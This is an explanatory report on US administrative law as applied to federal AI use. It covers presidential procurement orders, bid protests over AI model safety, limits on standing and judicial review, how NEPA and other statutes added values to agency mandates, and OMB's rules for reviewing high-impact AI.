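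President Carter used it against inflation. His 1978 order barred companies from federal contracts if they broke the administration's otherwise voluntary guidelines on wages and prices. Trade unions sued, and the trial judge ruled against the government. His opinion in *American Fed. of Labor v. Kahn* (Parker, 1979) described the order's announced purposes as slowing wage and price increases across the private economy.

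The government won on appeal in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), decided by the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Congress had passed the 1949 statute after the Hoover Commission recommended modernising how the government did business, and the majority concluded that Congress wanted the President to have flexibility. His order needed only a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. The majority reasoned that lower prices across the economy would reduce what the government itself paid, even if it sometimes had to turn away the cheapest bidder. The judges added that they were not writing the President a "blank check".

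The Justice Department read the decision as confirming "broad-ranging authority" and pointed out that the court had considered and rejected a narrower reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* found that even an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency might be enough, but that an order could fail if it conflicted with another statute. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because the order conflicted with federal labour law.

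### The contractor vaccine rule

President Biden tested the limits in September 2021 with an order that led agencies to require covid-19 vaccination for contractors' staff. His administration's economic argument was that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, which would reduce delays and costs on government contracts. The appeals courts split:

- The Sixth Circuit, in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2022), refused to let the rule take effect while the case continued. It reasoned that Congress had wanted an efficient purchasing system, which is different from making the contractors themselves more efficient.
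- The Eleventh Circuit, in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), kept the rule blocked for the parties that had sued, because a general statement of purpose was not enough to authorise it.
- The Fifth Circuit, in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), wanted clear permission from Congress for a measure of such importance. On the government's theory, it observed, a President could order contractors' staff to lose weight.
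- The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) because it found a close enough link to efficiency.

Biden revoked the order in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never settled the question. The courts split again in a similar dispute over a minimum wage for contractors' staff. The Fifth Circuit upheld the wage order and the Ninth Circuit rejected it, roughly reversing their earlier positions, so knowing which court will hear a case is not enough to predict the result.

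Whether an AI order is lawful depends a lot on whether it concerns the product or the company. Suppose a President allowed agencies to buy only models that had passed a government safety test. This order would set a standard for what the government receives, whereas the vaccine rule controlled the medical choices of contractors' staff. Even the stricter courts would probably accept the order if the test covered reliability and security. An order that required a developer to limit what it sells to private customers, or to pause its research, would be much closer to the vaccine rule. The President could say that safer companies make better suppliers, but three of the four courts found that kind of reasoning too loose.

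*Kahn* was decided five years before *Chevron*, so overruling *Chevron* doesn't remove its legal basis. But the President doesn't have to use this power, and nothing in the procurement statute clearly prevents a President who prefers fast adoption from leaving safety out of purchasing policy altogether.

### Two bids for the same job

Most purchases depend on a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, rather than on a presidential order. Suppose a benefits office wants a model that helps its staff read claims. Model A costs $2.0 million a year and model B costs $2.6 million. Model B did better in independent tests: it invented fewer facts, resisted more attempts to trick it into releasing private data, and gave less help to people planning cyberattacks.

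Whether the officer can choose B depends largely on the solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. In an ordinary competition, federal law requires the solicitation to list the significant factors that will affect the choice, which must include price. The officer must award the contract solely on the listed factors.

| How the office wrote the solicitation | Can B win on safety? | Likely protest |
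|---|---|---|
| Safety test results are a factor, and the office may pay more for a better offer | Yes, if the officer explains why the difference is worth $600,000 | A argues that the officer misread the tests or treated the two models unequally |
| Offers must reach a minimum safety score, and the cheapest one that does so wins | Only if A falls below the minimum | B argues that A didn't really pass |
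| "Technical quality" and price are the only factors | Probably for invented facts and leaks, less clearly for help with cyberattacks | A argues that the officer used a factor nobody had announced |
| The cheapest offer that can read claims wins | No | A protests if the officer picks B, and probably wins |
| Only a model with B's particular test certificate may compete | Yes, if the office needs that certificate | A objects before offers are due that the condition is needlessly restrictive |

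An officer who realises partway through a procurement that the solicitation left out safety can usually amend it and invite revised offers. This takes some time, but it is much less risky than quietly favouring B.

The officer also has to connect the tests to the office's needs, since the law allows restrictive conditions only to the extent necessary for those needs or where another law authorises them. Invented facts and leaked files would harm the office's own work. The cyberattack results are harder to use. The office has an obvious interest in preventing the model from attacking something while working on claims. But if the concern is that criminals might use model A, the office's choice makes almost no difference, because the developer will go on selling A to others. Choosing another model for that reason would mean using the contract to reward a more responsible company, which is closer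 to Carter's use of purchasing power and a doubtful thing for one office to do on its own.

The losing company can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO normally has 100 days to decide, and a prompt protest usually stops work on the contract in the meantime. Both bodies check that the officer followed the solicitation and the law and that the record supports the choice, but they don't score the models again. The officer's best defence would be a short memorandum giving the test results and explaining why B's advantages mattered for this job.

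B's developer has a harder time if it loses because the office never asked about safety. It must object to a defect in the solicitation before offers are due, and it needs a law or regulation that required the office to ask. A general belief that careful buyers test their software isn't enough. (Purchases below a low dollar threshold don't require competition at all, so a very cheap introductory offer for a chatbot may never face a rival who could protest.)

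### Who could sue over a missing review

Someone who isn't a bidder has to use the ordinary courts, where the main obstacle is *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress might later protect as wilderness. A statute required the bureau to manage the land "so as not to impair" its suitability for that protection. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the claim because a court can order an agency to act only where the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. Congress had set the bureau a mandatory goal but left it to choose the means, and the justices didn't want judges supervising the daily management of public land.

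A duty to "assure public health and safety" would fail this test for the same reason. A statutory duty to complete a written safety review before using a model would probably pass, but a judge could order the agency only to complete the review, not to reach a particular conclusion. An OMB memorandum is a doubtful basis for such a suit. In the Utah case, the bureau had promised in a land-use plan to monitor vehicles, but the Court found that outsiders couldn't enforce the promise. Executive orders usually end with a sentence denying that they create any enforceable rights.

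Challenging what the agency did with the model is often easier. If the benefits office rejects a claim because of model A's output, the claimant can appeal under the benefits statute without showing that anyone owed the public a safety review. It may be enough to show that the office had no good reason to trust the output, or that the evidence didn't support the decision. But a successful appeal would fix only that claim, and the office might keep using the model.

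A plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. The claimant who lost a pension has such an injury, but a hospital that fears the model might someday attack its network almost certainly doesn't. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that their fear depended on a long chain of guesses. An advocacy group can't gain standing by spending its own money on the issue, as the Court confirmed in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). So someone worried about loss of control may be unable to sue until the harm has happened.

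A plaintiff suing under the Administrative Procedure Act must also have an interest that the relevant statute arguably protects. Judges apply this test generously, but a hospital would have difficulty meeting it under GSA's purpose clause. A rival software company could more easily bring a case about economical purchasing than a neighbour could bring one about the risk of a cyberattack.

Courts can't review some decisions because Congress left them entirely to the agency. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), it refused to review how the Indian Health Service divided a lump sum from Congress among its programmes. Courts read this exception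 narrowly, and it doesn't cover contract awards, but it may well cover a decision to spend the technology budget on more licences and less testing.

If the model does damage the hospital's network, the hospital has a real injury and could seek compensation under the Federal Tort Claims Act. That act protects the government when employees make policy judgments, and a decision to skip an optional safety test could count as one. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this protection does not apply when an employee ignores a specific instruction in a statute, regulation or policy. The hospital might therefore be able to rely on an OMB memorandum that nobody could enforce before the damage, if the memorandum required a particular test and the office didn't carry it out.

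## How have agency mandates been amended to add new values?

Courts can only enforce duties that already exist. When Congress thought those duties left something out, it has passed an overlay statute, rewritten a single agency's purposes, split an agency, or assigned an outside body to oversee one. Presidents have also tried to add new values by executive order. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from environmental and nuclear law, where some of the changes are more than fifty years old.

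### NEPA put the environment into every mandate

In January 1969, the same month New Hampshire lost its case over reactor heat, an oil well on a federal lease blew out off Santa Barbara, California. Federal officials had given assurances that they had considered the environment and taken precautions against spills. Witnesses told Congress about this and many similar failures, and asked for an "action-forcing" mechanism to make agencies keep their promises.

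Congress responded with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). It passed both chambers with overwhelming support, according to Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ*, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. The first three provisions below are from the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*, and the last is from its *Efforts supplemental to existing authorizations* (2014).

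- Section 101 declares a policy of using "all practicable means" to protect the environment, so far as other essential national policies allow.
- Section 102 directs agencies to interpret and administer federal law in line with that policy "to the fullest extent possible". It also requires a "detailed statement" on the effects of, and alternatives to, any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment.
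- Section 103 gave every agency until 1 July 1971 to search its own statutes and rules for anything that prevented full compliance, and to propose corrections to the President.
- Section 105 makes NEPA's goals "supplementary" to the goals in agencies' existing statutes.

Because of Section 105, Congress didn't have to amend hundreds of purpose clauses one by one. Section 103 required each agency to look for the statutes that did conflict with the new values.

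*Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1971) is the main authority for treating an overlay statute as part of an agency's own mandate. The Atomic Energy Commission took eleven months to finish its rules for carrying out NEPA, and opponents of a nuclear plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay challenged them. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the commission, which had until then confined itself to radiation, was now "not only permitted, but compelled" to consider other environmental harm. He quoted NEPA's main sponsor, Senator Henry Jackson, who had said that no agency would be able to claim it had no mandate to consider the environment.

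Wright treated the policy in Section 101 as flexible but the procedures in Section 102 as strict, and he did not accept cost or delay as a reason to skip them. The members of Congress who wrote "to the fullest extent possible" had explained that an agency could skip those procedures only if existing law expressly prohibited compliance or made it impossible. They had also warned agencies not to avoid the procedures by reading their own statutes too narrowly.

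The court then rejected several of the commission's shortcuts. Under one rule, the environmental statement went to the licensing board with the rest of the file, but the board ignored it unless somebody objected to the project on environmental grounds. Wright called this a mockery of the act and thought it unrealistic to expect an opponent with enough information, energy and money to turn up every time. Another rule kept the environment out of any hearing announced before March 1971, fourteen months after NEPA took effect. The court also refused to let the board accept another agency's environmental certificate in place of its own weighing of costs and benefits. (For water quality, Congress largely reversed this part of the decision in 1972.)

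If judges read an AI safety statute the same way, a benefits office would itself have to consider the model's risks in its own use, even if there was a FedRAMP authorisation and no one had complained.

### What NEPA can't make an agency do

The D.C. Circuit had left judges some power to overturn a decision that clearly gave the environment too little weight, but the Supreme Court later removed most of that power. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State after predicting that development around it could harm air quality and a herd of mule deer. Many of the remedies in its plan were only suggestions for state and local governments, according to a case summary by AASHTO, the association of state transport officials. An appeals court held that the service had an "affirmative duty" to work out the necessary remedies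 before granting the permit.

The justices unanimously reversed, holding that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, 2025). Justice Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, as long as it had followed the procedures first. An AI statute on this model would let an office buy a chatbot it had found likely to attack other people's networks, if it published that finding first.

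An agency is also excused from NEPA when it can't obey both NEPA and another statute. A consumer protection law required developers who sold undeveloped land across state lines to file a disclosure with the housing department. The disclosure took effect after 30 days unless it was inadequate, and the department needed far longer than that to prepare an environmental statement. In *Flint Ridge Development Co. v. Scenic Rivers Association of Oklahoma* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court excused the department from preparing one because the two laws were in "clear and unavoidable conflict." A tight statutory deadline for deploying an AI system could similarly excuse an agency from a safety review.

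The most recent limit concerns how much an agency must say about a project's indirect effects. In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's environmental statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court faulted it for saying too little about the extra drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

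In his majority opinion, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Justice Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency must study the project in front of it but may leave out separate projects, even ones that the first project makes possible. Judges must also defer substantially to officials on how much to study. According to the National Law Review, lower courts have generally been highly deferential since the ruling.

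Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Railways generally must carry any lawful freight customers bring them, so the board could not have rejected the line because of the oil. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that, in their view, an agency need not study an effect that could not lawfully change its decision.

The wording of an overlay statute therefore matters a great deal. *Calvert Cliffs* treated NEPA as enlarging what an agency may act on, but the concurring justices looked to the agency's other statutes to decide what it could do about a given harm. GSA could use their reasoning to avoid reviewing the dangers a model poses to strangers, by arguing that its purpose clause doesn't let it refuse a cheap product on those grounds. Congress could prevent that argument by giving agencies express power to refuse or restrict an unsafe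 system. The majority's reasoning raises a separate problem, because an agency could probably use it to decline to study what a developer's private customers might do with the same model.

NEPA itself is unlikely to fill the gap for AI, even though Section 101 mentions "risk to health or safety, or other undesirable and unintended consequences". After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, residents argued that the government had to study the anxiety they would suffer if the undamaged reactor restarted. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that NEPA covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. Those effects include a data centre's water use but not a chatbot's leak of pension files.

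### What NEPA changed in practice

NEPA applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a 2014 report, GAO cited an estimate that fewer than 1% of reviews led to a full environmental impact statement, and that agencies handled about 95% through categorical exclusions, which cover classes of action an agency has declared exempt from detailed review. Most of the rest got a shorter environmental assessment, which an agency uses to decide whether the effects are significant enough to require a full statement.

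The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that NEPA created to oversee the process, found in 2020 that full statements completed from 2010 to 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, with a median of three and a half. GAO reported a median contractor cost of $1.4 million for the energy department's statements between 2003 and 2012. Most agencies don't track the cost, so the government-wide total is unknown. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for unusually complex projects.

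People disagree about how much of the delay NEPA itself causes. Engineering, funding and permits under other laws often proceed at the same time, so an environmental impact statement that takes four years may delay a project by less than that. Lawsuits are also rarer than the law's reputation suggests. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimated that about one decision in 450 is challenged in court. But those challenges may concern the largest projects, and they can take years. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), by Chiappa and colleagues at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, after an average of 4.2 years between the permit and the final ruling.

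Benefits are harder to measure, since records contain little about dams that an agency moved or never proposed. Taylor (1984), in *Making Bureaucracies Think*, studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service and found that NEPA brought environmental specialists into both agencies. These specialists had influence partly because their colleagues knew that outsiders could read an agency's environmental impact statement and sue over it. The lawsuits and the specialists made each other more effective, and Taylor doubted that either would have accomplished much alone.

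Karkkainen's *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) points out that agencies often add protections to a project to keep its expected harm below the level that triggers a full environmental impact statement. This may well be where NEPA does the most good, but officials seldom check afterward whether the protections worked. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987) compared 239 forecasts in old environmental statements with what had happened and found that fewer than a third were clearly accurate and many were too vague to test. AI reviews could have the same weakness, but it would be cheaper to fix because an office can measure a chatbot's error rate every month.

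### Other duties that apply to every agency

Congress has used the same method for other values, with very different degrees of force.

| Statute | What an agency must do | Can the duty rule out a choice? | Main outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA (1969) | Study significant environmental effects and alternatives | No | Lawsuits by people the project affects |
| Endangered Species Act, section 7 (1973) | Consult wildlife agencies and avoid jeopardising a protected species | Yes | Wildlife agencies and lawsuits |
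| Rehabilitation Act, section 508 (1986, rewritten 1998) | Buy and use technology that disabled people can use, unless this is an undue burden | Yes | Complaints and lawsuits by disabled people |
| E-Government Act, section 208 (2002) | Assess privacy before buying or building a system that handles personal information | No | OMB and public criticism |
| Federal information security law (2002, rewritten 2014) | Protect systems in proportion to the risk | Yes | OMB, CISA and yearly independent evaluations |

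Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act is the strictest of these. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), which concerned a nearly finished dam that threatened a small fish, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had given endangered species "the highest priorities", and that statements by the committees that kept funding the dam couldn't change that. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, partly because finishing it was poor value even at that stage, so in 1979 Congress exempted it through a spending bill. Legislators can therefore keep a strict duty in general but remove it for a project they care about.

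The dam has also led people to overestimate how often the act stops projects. In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, Malcom and Li (2015) examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. The service's findings didn't stop or extensively alter any project. The more likely explanation, at least in part, is that agencies redesign their projects early because they know the wildlife agencies could object. The duty may instead be weak, and the figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

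Section 508 is the closest precedent for AI because it is a rule about buying technology. The 1986 version relied on guidelines without real enforcement, and agencies largely ignored it. In 1998 Congress required binding technical standards, had them written into purchasing rules, and let disabled people file complaints and sue. Suppliers now routinely prepare reports on how accessible their products are. But in 2023, more than twenty years after the stronger duty began, fewer than 30% of agencies' most-viewed web pages and documents fully met the standards, according to GSA's first government-wide assessment under a new reporting law.

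Privacy assessments show how much a review depends on who carries it out. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared two departments that were subject to the same section of the same act and had projects using radio tags in travel documents. The homeland security department, which had a privacy officer with her own staff and a statutory position, produced a detailed assessment and dealt with criticism openly. The State Department's assessment of its electronic passport was brief and perfunctory, and the department made important security changes only after a public outcry.

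Outsiders have had little success suing over privacy assessments. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Commerce* (2019), a privacy group sued because the department had not finished its assessments before adding a citizenship question to the census. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case for lack of standing because the late assessment had not itself harmed any of the group's members. NEPA plaintiffs can establish standing more easily because they can usually identify a river or forest that they use.

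### Rewriting one agency's purposes

After NEPA had applied to dam licences for sixteen years, Congress concluded that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, successor to the power commission in the *NAACP* case, still paid too little attention to fish. The Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986 ordered the commission to give "equal consideration" to energy conservation, fish and wildlife, recreation and other environmental goals when it decides whether to license a dam.

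The act also required the commission to adopt the conditions that federal and state wildlife agencies recommended for each licence, unless it found, with published reasons, that they conflicted with the law. Before the act, the commission could note the agencies' advice without following it.

In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists*, DeShazo and Freeman (2005) found that the commission took environmental goals more seriously in its licensing after 1986. They attributed much of the change to pressure from the wildlife agencies, which now had a formal role and the expertise to use it. The timing doesn't prove that the new wording caused the improvement, because public opinion and the courts were also changing. But their explanation fits what happened under NEPA, where internal specialists gained influence when outsiders could hold the agency to the specialists' findings.

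The clearest example came in 1997, when the commission refused a new licence for the Edwards Dam in Maine and ordered the owner to remove it, mainly so that fish could return to the Kennebec River. The commission had never ordered the removal of a working dam against the owner's wishes. Most dams got their licences, however. Courts have held that equal consideration doesn't mean equal treatment, so the commission can still prefer power to fish if it explains why.

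*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) offers a general account of why the commission needed this push. An agency with several goals tends to neglect those that conflict with its main job and are hard to measure. Superiors reward officials for output they can count, such as kilowatts or board feet of timber, but the health of a river is harder to put in a yearly report. Adding a goal to the purpose clause doesn't change these incentives. Biber considers giving another agency a role, either as a lobbyist with a right to comment or as a regulator with a power to refuse. The second remedy is stronger, but a regulator with a single purpose of its own may ignore the benefits of the project.

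GSA fits Biber's description closely. It can report its AI savings to the nearest hundred million dollars but has no comparable figure for attacks avoided. If Congress simply inserted "safe" between "economical" and "efficient", GSA's staff would still have strong reason to concentrate on price.

In 1996, Congress changed the wording of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) mandate but little else. The FAA had been responsible since 1958 for both regulating air safety and promoting civil aviation. That May, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of having protected a growing airline. In October, Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's aims and made safety the highest priority.

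The legislators who negotiated the final text said they didn't intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, only to correct a public perception that promotion and safety conflicted. The FAA kept relying heavily on manufacturers' employees to certify new aircraft, and Congress later encouraged it to delegate more. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee concluded that this arrangement had undermined the FAA's oversight. Amending the purpose clause hadn't prevented this, because the FAA's closeness to Boeing came from its staffing, its budget and other parts of the law.

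Congress can also amend an agency's purpose to make it less cautious. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that its work would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The statement the commission approved in January 2025 describes the agency's task as "enabling" the safe and secure use of nuclear technology. Supporters argued that slow licensing also harms people, because it keeps coal and gas plants open longer. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists feared a return to the time when the nuclear regulator also promoted the industry. The act did not change the underlying legal standard, adequate protection of public health and safety, so its effect will depend largely on how staff interpret the new mission statement.

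### Splitting an agency or adding an outside overseer

The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power. By the early 1970s, its own safety researchers were complaining that managers played down their doubts about emergency cooling systems. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 formally separated the two roles by abolishing the commission. Its research and weapons work went to a new agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy, and its licensing work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

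The new regulator started with the old one's staff and rules. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced regulation. A split removes the formal conflict of interest immediately, but it can't change the habits of several thousand people. It can also leave the regulator with less expertise, because the engineers who best understand a technology may stay with the side that builds it. For frontier AI, the government would have a different problem, because much of the expertise is in private companies.

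The 1974 act also left a large gap, because the energy department's predecessor kept the factories and reactors that made nuclear weapons and continued to judge their safety itself. In the 1980s, investigators found serious contamination and badly ageing equipment at several sites. The Chernobyl accident added to concern about the old production reactors. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small independent body with five members and its own technical staff.

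The board inspects sites and makes recommendations, but it can't fine the energy department or shut a plant. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the President. The energy department has accepted most of the recommendations at least in part, though it has often been slow to carry them out.

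This arrangement is relevant to AI in national security agencies because it gives an outside body access to secret work without authority over the mission. Its weak point is that the agency can try to restrict that access. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that limited what the board's staff could see and whom they could talk to. The board protested, and in December 2019 Congress strengthened its right to obtain information and enter facilities. If the board's access had depended on the department's goodwill, it would not have had this remedy.

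### Orders that a later President can revoke

A President can direct agencies to pursue a new value without going through Congress. On 11 February 1994, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, which directed each agency to make environmental justice "part of its mission" by addressing pollution and other harms that fell disproportionately on minority and poor communities. The order came as close to amending every agency's mandate as an executive order can, but it applied only as far as existing law allowed and expressly denied anyone the right to sue over it.

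Agencies wrote strategies and added the subject to many environmental reviews. But in 2019 GAO found that most lacked up-to-date plans and had no way to assess their progress. President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025, his second day back in office. It had lasted almost 31 years because no earlier President had chosen to revoke it.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to review federal programmes and make recommendations, without clearly giving it power to bind other agencies. In 1977 President Carter filled this gap with an executive order, and CEQ issued government-wide rules the following year. Agencies and courts routinely applied such rules for nearly five decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *National Environmental Policy Act*. The rules covered many details missing from the short statute,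 including how to treat the combined effects of several projects.

In *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* (November 2024), a panel of the D.C. Circuit declared that CEQ had never had authority to issue binding rules. Most of the court's judges soon distanced themselves from that statement, which the panel hadn't needed to decide the case. This hardly mattered, because President Trump had already rescinded Carter's order on 20 January 2025 and told CEQ to propose removing the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Council on Environmental Quality Rescinds NEPA Regulations*. CEQ removed the rules effective 11 April 2025, before it had dealt with public comments, and confirmed the decision in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

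Agencies now write their own procedures. CEQ still offers a template and guidance, which it updated in September 2025 to "promote consistency", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. It is uncertain whether the change will speed anything up. Ruple, Pidot and Pleune argue in *The Trump Administration's Self-Inflicted Problem* that repealing the common rules will delay energy and infrastructure projects. A developer who needs approval from four agencies for a pipeline may now have to deal with four sets of procedures, each without the court decisions that had settled what the old rules meant.

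The statute itself is still in force. An agency that prepared no environmental statement for a project that clearly needed one would still violate Section 102, and an affected neighbour could sue. No statute required agencies to make environmental justice part of their missions, as Clinton's order had. After the order was revoked, an agency could usually stop considering the subject unless another law or its own regulations required it to continue.

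## What review must US civilian agencies carry out before using AI?

A US civilian agency must test an AI system and assess its effects before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. For most other uses, the government-wide AI rules let the agency choose whether to review the system. Two statutes direct OMB to issue guidance on agencies' AI, and OMB decided what that guidance would require. A new administration can therefore change almost all of the review requirements, but it can't stop issuing guidance unless Congress changes the law.

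### What Congress required and what it left to OMB

The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to send agency heads a memorandum on their use of AI. In it, OMB must guide agencies' policies on buying and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers, and identify best practices for reducing bias and unintended effects. Each agency must publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a statement that it doesn't use AI and doesn't expect to. The current memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to renew these plans every two years until 2036.

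The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 put the inventories of AI uses into law. It also required OMB to align AI contracts with its guidance, and to address any other concern its director considers relevant "to ensure appropriate use and protection of privacy and Government data".

OMB defined high-impact AI, listed the tests an agency must run and ordered agencies to switch off systems that fail them; neither act does any of this. When OMB asked for comments on its first draft in late 2023, one commenter doubted that it had the power to make agencies stop using AI that broke its rules. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to the comments, cites both acts in support of that power and adds that they complement OMB's long-standing authority to set binding policy on how agencies manage information and technology.

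The long-standing authority is probably OMB's best argument, because it expressly covers information technology. The 2020 act mostly calls for advice and best practices from OMB. In the wording quoted from the 2022 act, "appropriate use" could mean the use of AI or only the use of data. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to settle the question without deferring to OMB. But it is hard to see who would sue. An agency that objected would be suing the President's own budget office, and the President could order it to comply.

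OMB's reluctance to punish agencies probably matters more. Other commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance, but it declined to commit to that, partly because the statutes and executive orders on AI didn't specify such a penalty. An agency that keeps a non-compliant system running therefore breaks a rule but faces no automatic consequence.

### Who decides that a use is high-impact

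OMB issued its first memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024 and replaced it with the current one, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. OMB describes the current requirements as consistent with the same two acts and with two of President Trump's executive orders. M-25-21 doesn't apply to national security systems, exempts some pilots, and lets agencies waive some practices.

Under M-25-21, every agency has a chief AI officer who both promotes AI and oversees its risks. The officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, keeps a central record of the decisions, and can overrule a colleague who has decided that a use isn't high-impact. But OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to identify and accept risks, so the programme that wants a tool may also make the original decision about whether its use is high-impact.

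A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
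- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, deciding benefit claims and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

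This presumption is limited because it covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. An official who concludes that a tool merely assists can argue that it falls outside both the general definition and the list. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses in the 2025 inventory that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study of the inventories, told FedScoop that many agencies gave "principal basis" as the reason, and she considers the definition "extremely narrow".

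Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would ask instead whether the AI plays any part in making the decision. Officials could answer that question more easily, since most serious systems inform a person who then decides. But her test would cover many more tools, perhaps even a search engine that finds the right regulation for a claims officer. Agencies have few people who can do these reviews, and time spent reviewing search engines would leave less for systems that score people.

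Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the 2024 definition of "rights-impacting" AI already used the phrase "principal basis", which also appears in the Trump administration's memorandum. The memorandum mainly narrowed the list of presumed uses, which in 2024 had covered tools that would "significantly influence" an outcome.

### When a person reviews the AI's work

Under M-25-21, a use of AI can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The memorandum doesn't specify how much of their own work that person must do before the AI stops being a principal basis for the decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, answered this question for hiring in August 2026.

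MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* describes when using AI to review résumés counts as high-impact. A model can extract and summarise an applicant's qualifications without the use being high-impact, as long as the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If the official just approves the model's output, the use is high-impact. Agencies still have to examine their own workflow and record their reasons.

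OPM's rule is sensible in principle because it depends on what the human contributes, but that contribution is difficult to check. The memo is meant to help cut the average time to hire to 80 days, and an official who reads every résumé in full saves little time. After a few hundred accurate summaries, many people would start skimming the originals. The use would then become high-impact without any change to the software, and the agency might not notice.

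FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported OPM's view that AI uses that support applicant evaluation would likely fall outside the stricter category. OPM has no general power to interpret OMB's memorandum for benefits or policing, but other agencies could easily adopt its reasoning.

The label also affects how much the public can see, because OMB requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually in their inventories.

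### The seven minimum practices

Once an agency labels a use of AI high-impact, it must carry out seven practices. Several have qualifications that leave much to the agency's judgement.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results it expects in real conditions and plan how to reduce the risks | If it can't see the model or code, it may query the service or have the vendor run test data |
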